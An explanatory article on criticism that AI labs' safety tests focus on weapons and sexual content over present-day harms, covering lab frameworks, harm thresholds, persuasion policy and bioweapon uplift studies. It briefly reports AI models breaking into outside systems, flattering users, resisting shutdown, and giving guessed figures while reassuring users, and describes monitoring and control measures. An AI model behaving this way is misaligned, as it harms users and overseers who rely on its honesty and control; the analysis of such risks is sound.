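# The criticism that AI labs' safety tests focus on weapons and sexual content and neglect present-day harms

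## The criticism and the tests it is aimed at

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether the model can cause, assist or avoid a defined harm. Some tests measure whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. In others, testers request forbidden material, including sexual material, and count how often the model declines or answers safely. Critics object that this work neglects present-day harms, which they attribute to systems already in use, such as lost jobs, false information and emotional dependence on chatbots. The size of several of these harms is disputed, as is whether any test before release could detect them.

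A lab reports its test results in a system card, which it publishes with the model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page is a public index of these cards for its image generator and language models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports OpenAI's tests of how the model handled requests for prohibited material, treated users under 18, withstood prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, and answered health questions. OpenAI also measured how often the model made factual errors and whether it respected restrictions while working on a computer, and ran simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Labs therefore test for more than weapons and sexual content, and the bluntest form of the criticism, that they test for nothing else, is false. The serious forms concern how much weight each test gets, what it measures, and which harms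 no test covers.

### Two tracks of testing

Labs test for weapons and sexual content separately, under different rules and with different consequences for a release, though critics often group the two together.

Labs address weapons in what may be called severe-harm frameworks, published policies that list the gravest risks, set capability thresholds for them, and tie release to safeguards. According to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, with thresholds mainly for bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Employment, false information and emotional dependence are not among them. Under the criteria in OpenAI's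 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic's threshold, for example, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. In 2025, the company applied the protections tied to this threshold to Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional" step.

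A result on this track can change what a lab's own rules allow it to do with a model. In a recent case, OpenAI announced before releasing Astra that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of skill at cyberattack, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards even for internal use. The company encrypted the stored copies of the model, monitored its use of tools, and paused internal work that did not comply.

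Legal requirements have begun to add risks to the list. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. It covers cybersecurity, CBRN, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", the last of which is not one of the three tracked categories.

Sexual content falls under content-policy tests, which measure whether a model follows its lab's rules about what it may produce. The scores that OpenAI published for its GPT-5 model in October 2025 covered more than a dozen categories. Two were sexual, one for exploitative material and one for material involving minors. The others included hate, harassment, extremism, personal data, illicit activity, self-harm, "emotional reliance" and "mental health". The same table of content-policy results therefore covers both sexual content and one of the harms that critics say is neglected in favor of it.

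The usual test is a refusal test. For Astra, OpenAI assembled conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use, ran the model on them, and counted the share of responses that did not violate its policies. Outright refusals and safe partial answers both pass, so a model could score perfectly on this test by refusing everything. OpenAI also checked for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks like a forbidden one.

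Weapons evaluations also begin with what a model *could* do for someone who got past its safeguards, while content evaluations examine what it *does* when asked. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, draws a related distinction between tests run before a lab adds safety measures, which reveal raw capability, and tests run afterwards, which show whether the measures work. The two kinds of evaluation partly overlap. Once a lab believes a model has dangerous knowledge, refusals become part of its defence against weapons misuse, and the hostile prompts OpenAI used on Astra covered biology and cybersecurity as well as violence.

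### Three levels at which harm can be measured

A second distinction, between the levels at which a harm can appear, explains much of what the critics find missing. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues proposed it at Google DeepMind, a frontier lab, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They defined safety evaluation to cover both the risk of harm to people or institutions and harm that has already happened, and they sorted evaluations by their target.

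The first level covers the model alone, meaning its outputs, training data and filters. The second covers a person using the model, where the result depends on who that person is, what they want and the setting. The third covers the model's effects on wider systems, such as the economy, public institutions and the natural environment.

Their worked example was false information. At the first level, testers can measure how often a model produces untrue statements. The second level is whether people believe those statements, which depends on the reader and on how the application labels its output, so measuring it takes a study of people. The third is whether trust in the news declines, which also depends on things like the public's habits and the strength of fact-checking institutions. A model might do badly at the first level and cause little damage at the third, or do well at the first and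 still cause damage, for instance if millions of people come to rely on it for the same slightly slanted summaries.

Weidinger and colleagues then surveyed the evaluations that existed in October 2023 and found that they clustered at the first layer. Few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Three years of model releases have since made that count out of date, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among human annotators, still sets out the same three layers.

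Astra's emotional-reliance evaluation simulates the user and scores the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. This is more realistic than a single question and answer, but it still measures the model's behavior rather than whether a lonely person's life gets better or worse. Job loss is a third-level harm because it depends on what employers do. Many third-level harms are also spread over many people and long periods, with no single event to mark them. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that an effect too small to detect in one conversation may become visible only across a society, and that a system's direct impact may remain unknown until after deployment. Until then, researchers have to rely on forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies.

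### Who makes the criticism

The people who object to the labs' priorities do not all have the same neglected harm in mind.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the neglected harm is military. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They wrote in October 2024 that attention to CBRN weapons was a focus on "hypothetical and narrow themes" and had "occluded a much-needed conversation" about surveillance and the selection of targets. They fear that personal data in commercial models will be used for both. As a precedent they cite targeting systems used in Gaza, though they acknowledge that these were not general-purpose models. Much of their criticism is aimed at government policy rather than release tests, particularly at rules that apply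 only above a set amount of computing power. People who quote them in support of more work on jobs or chatbots use their criticism of the focus on CBRN weapons but leave out their concern about military uses.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) come closest to the popular version of the complaint in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Their group, the AI Disclosures Project, includes the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. They classified the safety and reliability papers of five companies and six universities, and wrote that "user, system, and society-level impacts remain neglected." By their count, only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. But they contrast research before deployment with research after it, and they see the field as crowded with work on model alignment and testing in general, rather than on weapons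 or sexual content in particular.

The critics want more post-release monitoring, which measures how people use a model and what happens as a result. Ilan Strauss gave a recent example in his summary for the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025). After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users complained that it flattered them and agreed with everything, and the company admitted that it had no deployment evaluations tracking such behaviour.

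The EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has published evidence on the sexual-content half of the criticism. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared first-party evaluation, by a model's developer, with third-party evaluation, by anyone else. Of seven kinds of social impact, both groups reported most consistently on sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violent material. Interviews with ten people from model developers and related organisations suggested reasons. One said that companies worry about reputational damage and that toxicity is already "in the corporate risk management model", while bias is not. Another thought that sensitive content was easier to define and measure than the alternatives.

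By autumn 2026 the argument had become angrier. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace of development, and several labs had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. On 22 September Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, called existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, "a most effective sleight of hand". He argued that it focuses regulation, money and engineering on tomorrow's disasters and "never on eliminating today's (now yesterday's) relatively tractable, actual harms". His list of actual harms includes misinformation, suicides and emotional attachment to chatbots. It also includes cyberattacks by AI agents and help for people seeking bioweapons, both of which severe-harm frameworks cover. He objects to speculation about extinction, and that objection applies only partly to weapons testing.

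### Four claims

These writers differ on what the labs neglect and why. Their criticism contains at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support another, so judging the criticism as a whole would settle little.

*Concentration* is the claim that labs put most of their safety effort into weapons tests and content tests. Evidence on this could come from an inventory of system cards and from figures for the staff, computing power and money behind each kind of test. It also matters which results can delay a release, since a lab may run a test, publish the score and never act on it. Outsiders can see the cards and the frameworks but not the budgets. Neither of the two large surveys shows how weapons testing compares with everything else, because Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their count and Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations in fields such as biosecurity.

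The claim about *validity* is that the tests might fail to track harm even if labs spread their effort perfectly. To check this, researchers have to compare scores with outcomes. For weapons, the question is whether people achieve more in practice with a model than without it. Ho and Berg (2025) raise this question about the labs' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* For content, the question is whether people come to less harm with a model that scores higher. OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, because it built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests are useful for comparing one model with the next but poor for estimating how often anyone gets hurt. The tests that critics would like to see more of may also fail to track harm.

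The claim about *proportion*, that present-day harms deserve a larger share of the effort, depends on estimates of how likely and how large a catastrophe would be, how many people AI harms now and how badly, and what an extra month of testing would achieve in either case. It also requires a judgement about how to weigh a small chance of mass death against smaller injuries that are already happening. It depends too on who should do the work, since someone can regard job loss as the most important effect of AI and still think that a labour ministry is better placed to measure it than a lab's test team. Millar argues that large failures tend to grow out of small ones, so repairing today's faults also reduces the risk of disaster. If true, this would ease the trade-off, and it can be tested by tracing the causes of actual incidents.

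*Crowding out* is the causal claim that present-day harms would receive more attention if catastrophe received less. It is the hardest of the four to establish. A lopsided distribution of effort does not prove it, because total effort may grow. Better evidence would be budgets, staffing or legislation that shifted from one concern to the other over time, or experiments on whether reading about extinction makes people care less about nearer problems. The blogger Scott Alexander mocks the idea as a belief that every inch of newsprint on extinction is "one less inch that can be spent on plagiarism and water use". He replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without ties to the industry are just as worried. This bears on whether the warnings are a deliberate distraction, but sincere warnings can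 also draw attention away from present-day harms.

Some of the critics' own evidence suggests other causes for the gaps in testing. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company has little reason to publish research that makes its product look harmful. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If such incentives are the main cause, a lab that stopped testing for bioweapons risks would not necessarily start testing for effects on loneliness or unemployment.

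## How "severe harm" is defined, and what the definition leaves out

Whether a bad test result can delay a release depends largely on whether the lab's severe-harm framework lists the risk. If it doesn't, the framework doesn't require the lab to act, however bad the result. The criticism that testing concentrates on certain harms is therefore partly about how harms get listed.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out which risks the company tracks and defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An airliner crash that killed 300 people would fall far short of this threshold, as would a flood that cost $50 billion.

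### The five criteria

Size alone does not put a risk on the list. OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category, the kind that can hold back a release, if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
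- *Severe*: at least one plausible scenario reaches the threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

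OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for these. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the scenarios behind each category and recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in a category needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

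Some capabilities could contribute to severe harm but fail one of the criteria. OpenAI can put these in a second group, the Research Categories, where it works on scenarios and tests until it can measure the risk properly. This group includes nuclear and radiological weapons. A nuclear weapon would clearly cause severe harm, but OpenAI argues that it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. The criteria therefore exclude some weapons as well as most social harms.

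Including a harm on the list can delay a lab's work. In August 2026 OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it acted because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack and because an OpenAI model had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework would not have required any particular response if Astra had instead been extraordinarily good at changing people's minds.

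### Three cases

Suppose first that a model helps someone with basic scientific training to grow and release a known pathogen. OpenAI tracks this risk, and the case meets all five criteria. OpenAI divides the pathway to harm into five stages, from the idea to the release, and tests models on the sensitive information needed at each. A successful attack could kill thousands. The pathogen is not new, and a trained microbiologist might have grown it in 2021, so the case counts as net new only because the criterion covers who can act. The harm is not instantaneous, since an epidemic takes weeks to spread, but nobody can reverse the deaths.

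In the second case, a political group uses a model to write and adapt messages for millions of voters and changes the result of a national election. Propaganda tailored to each voter at almost no cost may well be net new, even though propaganda itself is old. The fifth criterion is arguable, since persuasion is slow but a country can rarely rerun an election. Measurement is harder, because a test before release can show that a model changes minds in a study, but a campaign's effect also depends on its reach, its audience and what the other side does.

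The severity criterion is the clearest obstacle to including persuasion. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a stolen election might not cause enough of any of them to meet the threshold. OpenAI has not assessed persuasion against each criterion, but it cites its definition of severe harm when explaining why persuasion does not qualify. A campaign that incited a massacre could meet the definition, but it would be hard to build a test that closely tracks this kind of harm, because it depends on the decisions of many people.

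The third case is the gradual loss of an occupation. OpenAI's framework does not discuss employment, so this example applies its criteria to a question the company has not decided. Imagine that employers spend eight years replacing three million workers who each earn $50,000 a year. By the end, the lost wages come to $150 billion a year, or $300 billion over two years. The framework has no rule on whether to subtract the employers' savings and whatever the workers earn elsewhere when calculating "economic damage", so the case could meet the severity criterion. It also has a plausible pathway, and the tools of 2021 could not have done most of this work. Tests can show whether a model can do the occupation's tasks, but not whether employers will use it.

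The fifth criterion excludes job loss because it happens over years and feasible remedies exist, such as unemployment insurance, retraining and transfers funded by taxing the gains. The exclusion holds even if governments don't use these remedies, so a worker who loses a career at 58 might not find it persuasive.

However, OpenAI has applied the criteria somewhat flexibly. It tracks AI self-improvement, although faster research does not directly kill anyone. It says a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Critics can fairly ask why OpenAI accepts this indirect path to harm for self-improvement but not a similar one for persuasion.

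### The removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, included persuasion as a category. A model reached the Critical threshold if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work on standards and state laws for labelling the origin of AI-generated content. It said it would handle the rest through its published rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It also promised to keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being.

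Several of the experts interviewed for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *Fortune*) disagreed with the decision. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies dropped risks from their guidelines just as their systems came close to posing them.

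The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with much ordinary persuasion. He objected that no social response could cope with a model at the old Critical level. He thought even the High level, roughly a model able to change a country's course, was too serious for OpenAI to leave to others. He argued that the purpose of such a framework is to track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

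Meeting Radsch's objection would require OpenAI to lower its threshold, which by design excludes harms like the one the child in Radsch's example suffers. Mowshowitz's argument doesn't require a lower threshold, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could presumably cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI's reply about existing policies addresses today's influence campaigns much better than it addresses such a model.

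An AI safety researcher who spoke to *Fortune* anonymously defended the change, saying that terms of service seemed a reasonable way to deal with disinformation. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. That is a fair reason to keep persuasion out of the Tracked Categories, but a weaker one for leaving it out of the framework altogether, because OpenAI created the Research Categories in the same revision partly for capabilities it could not yet measure rigorously.

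### Manipulation returns without a threshold

Thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject of manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The newer document's category of harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

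OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, each with examples, for the other three risks in that document, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluating models beforehand. This makes sense because an influence operation consists of accounts, money and coordination as well as text, and an investigator can see patterns across accounts that no test of a single model would reveal.

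OpenAI decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category. It lists manipulation as a category but gives no tiers for it, so reviewers have no level to compare a model with, and no specified result would stop a release. Uncertainty alone does not explain the gap, since OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory. It also has not said how much manipulation its monitoring would have to find before it restricted or withdrew a model.

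Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document with the same title, has a similar gap. Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control to it in February 2026, after the EU's Code of Practice and new laws in New York and California. It has not set thresholds for either risk and is still researching how to evaluate them. Microsoft screens its models with tests of general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and examines in depth only those that do well. A model that is unusually good at manipulation but has ordinary scores on these tests might therefore not be examined in depth, though Microsoft intends to test more directly for dangerous capabilities as methods improve.

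Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still lists manipulation separately among the misuse levels.

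Google DeepMind also tests for manipulation with human participants. In the method it described (Google DeepMind, 2026), researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour. The company still calls the capability level exploratory, and such a study cannot predict an election, but it shows that a lab can measure manipulation in some form.

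The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets the highest bar of the four companies and relies least on numbers. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with goals of their own, and the automation of research.

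| Framework | Harms that qualify | Risks covered | Position on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident | CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | Listed, without tiers |
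| Anthropic (July 2026) | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems and the like | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Severe risks from advanced AI | CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Exploratory capability level |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | Threats to national security or to public safety at scale | CBRN, cyberattack, autonomy, loss of control, manipulation | Listed, without thresholds |

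None of these companies lists job loss as a risk, though two of them set thresholds based on how far a model could replace workers. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether its models could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Microsoft rates a model as high-risk for autonomy if it can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days. Both companies treat the ability to replace people as a sign of danger because they want early warning of AI that speeds up its own development or acts without supervision. Their thresholds don't address the effect on the people replaced, but the measurements could still be useful for forecasting unemployment.

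Listing a harm as severe can also commit a lab to less than it once did. GovAI, an AI governance research group, notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

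### The single-incident rule

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk. OpenAI restates the threshold as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident", though the statute also counts serious injuries. This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's own, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

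The definition excludes diffuse harm, however large the total, because a model poses a catastrophic risk under the rule only if a single incident could result in more than 50 deaths. For example, a hypothetical chatbot with a billion users might contribute each year to one additional death for every ten million users. That would be 100 deaths a year, twice the legal threshold, but they would not meet the definition because each would be a separate incident.

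Often there is no incident to count. If a chatbot leaves many people slightly lonelier, the harm may show up only as a difference between two groups in a survey, and no investigator could say which people the chatbot had made lonelier. Job loss is also hard to count, because lost wages are not obviously property damage. Even if a lawyer argued that one faulty chatbot update is a single incident no matter how many people it reaches, someone would still have to trace more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property losses, to that update.

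Legislators had practical reasons to write the rule this way. A company can date an incident, report it and investigate it, and a regulator can tell whether the company did so. To add up small harms across a population, they would need to know how many people would have been harmed without the product, and researchers disagree about that for nearly every harm on the critics' list.

The EU's AI Act uses a looser definition. It defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a diffuse harm could qualify in principle. The Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, focuses more narrowly on four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation.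 Manipulation's place in the Code was uncertain during drafting. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried because the latest draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

The laws partly reflect the companies' own judgement about which harms matter most. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The laws have also influenced the frameworks, as Microsoft's update shows. Legal pressure has brought manipulation back into company documents faster than it has produced thresholds for it.

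### The labs' case for a high bar

The labs point to other work on harms below the bar. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its wider safety work covers many lesser ones. Anthropic cites its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and wants to keep its framework focused on the measures that matter most for catastrophic risk. Microsoft assigns risks that depend heavily on local laws, customs and uses to its general AI governance programme.

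This is convincing as an account of what these particular documents are for. A rule that can halt training should apply to few things, or staff will learn to work around it. Halting training is also a poor remedy for some of the harms in question. If an occupation is disappearing over eight years because many companies sell capable models, delaying one company's model by two months will make little difference to the people in that occupation.

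The reply answers the concentration claim less well. In their severe-harm frameworks, the labs describe dangerous capabilities, name who decides, and set out what should follow. When they refer readers to other teams and policies, they do not identify any level of false information or emotional dependence at which those teams could hold back a model. The other work may be excellent, and a company can enforce its usage policy against people who break it, but outsiders still have much less to hold the company to.

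OpenAI now has an opportunity to change this. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026 and was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*. It appears not to have released a new version by early December.

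OpenAI has described plans to extend the framework to more stages of a model's life, with stronger monitoring, alignment and security during training as well as after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, takes a similar approach, with sections on containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not propose restoring persuasion to the list or adding any other diffuse harm.

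## Weapons uplift: what the studies measure

A lab that lists biological and chemical weapons as severe risks still has to estimate a particular model's uplift, which is how much easier the model would make an attack compared with what people could do without it. If a user would have found the same explanation in a textbook ten minutes later, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the model's answer looks.

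Let *H* be the share of people who succeed at a task with ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and *A* the share who succeed when they also have the model. Researchers can then state uplift in two ways:

- as a difference, *D* = *A* − *H*
- as a ratio, *U* = *A* / *H*

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio. It has no units, so it allows comparisons between tasks scored in different ways, but it hides the starting point. If the model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the ratio is 5, and four more people succeed out of every 1,000 who try. If the model raises the rate from 20% to 100%, the ratio is also 5, but 800 more succeed.

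Suppose a model raises a person's chance of writing a workable plan from 20% to 100% but doesn't help with any later step, and only 0.5% of people with a workable plan carry it out. Without the model, 20% × 0.5% = 0.1% of people succeed overall. With it, 100% × 0.5% = 0.5% do. Both the chance of writing a workable plan and the chance of completing an attack increase fivefold, but the first rises by 80 percentage points and the second by 0.4. A trial that scores only plans would measure the 80-point increase.

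Ratios can also mislead when the baseline success rate is very low or high. If nobody succeeds without the model, *H* is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a wholly new ability. But in a small trial, *H* can be zero by chance. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a comparison group of ten would still contain no successes about 60% of the time. A high baseline limits how large the ratio can be. If 25% succeed unaided, the ratio cannot exceed four.

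A study's results also depend on its baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned with either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This comparison shows how much Beam adds to the help already available from Kimi K3. That is sensible for a single release, but over a long series of releases, each model could add little to the one before while the last gave far more help than a search engine.

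### Knowledge questions

In the cheapest tests, testers put a fixed set of biology questions to the model and a computer marks the answers, with no user involved. In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted question sets of this kind as about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative question set. In it, the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and the questions are meant to depend on practical knowledge that a web search won't turn up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its September 2026 system card. Other question sets are less like anything an attacker would do. In one, the model must spot errors that the question writers inserted into published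 procedures, but Ho and Berg pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct version.

Most of these sets are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. Ho and Berg argued that a low score is good evidence of low risk but that a high score is ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of the real work. Models soon score well on harder replacements too. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three longer tasks that combine biology with programming, and every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. In a physical check, a laboratory robot running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences, so success on a computer can carry over to the laboratory when a machine does the handling.

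Automatic marking can also make a test unreliable. Anthropic has long tested whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire the test because the marking can fail approaches that might work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus.

Even a perfect question set would measure neither *H* nor *A*, because it tests the model alone, and uplift depends on what a person manages to do with the answers.

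### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists play an attacker, work through a scenario with the model and judge how much it helped. Anthropic's experts generally used a version of Mythos 5.1 without its trained refusals. They rated uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. They also rated the feasibility of the resulting plan on a separate scale from 0 to 3.

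The biologists gave a median uplift score of 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4.

Experts can notice problems that a fixed answer key would miss. They found that Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten, supplied figures that turned out to be guesses, and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. But they could only estimate uplift, because no second group attempted the same scenario without the model. The panels are also small. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three covering chemical weapons. An average is not very informative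 when one of three experts gives a zero and the other two do not.

Anthropic also runs tabletop exercises on defensive problems that stand in for offensive ones. In September, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three did not. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best of the other teams beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The exercise suggests that a capable model can close much of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist, though five teams are too few to estimate how much.

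Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. None of them tried to do it without the model, so this is a belief about *H* rather than a measurement of it. In the November exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, 27 of 32 participants made similar statements, according to system card figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). No report in the exercise has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

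### Trials of written plans

A controlled trial supplies the missing comparison by giving one group the internet and another the internet plus a model. Both groups write a plan, and experts score the results. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the early trials in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had tested 45 people in teams, and OpenAI had tested 100 people, half of them with biology doctorates. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for the groups with a model. An earlier classroom exercise had reported worrying results, but it had no comparison group. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about language models and bioweapons.

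Those trials used models of the GPT-4 generation. "Not significant" means only that a gap of the size observed could easily have arisen by chance, which is nearly always true in a small trial unless the effect is very large. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that anyone claiming safety should instead have to show that the effect falls below a limit set in advance.

Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 had a clearer result but is much harder to interpret. The group with only the internet scored 25%, according to Ho and Berg. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which compares past trials, reports that people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. The ratio for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70, and each condition had eight to ten people. A ratio of 2.53 implies a score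 of about 63% for the Opus 4 group, a gain of 38 percentage points.

Anthropic had set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at a ratio of 5. Ho and Berg noticed that five times 25% is 125%, so the threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic had not said whether they could. It also had not published the scoring rubric, so outsiders could not tell what a plan that scored 63% contained or how far it was from a dangerous one.

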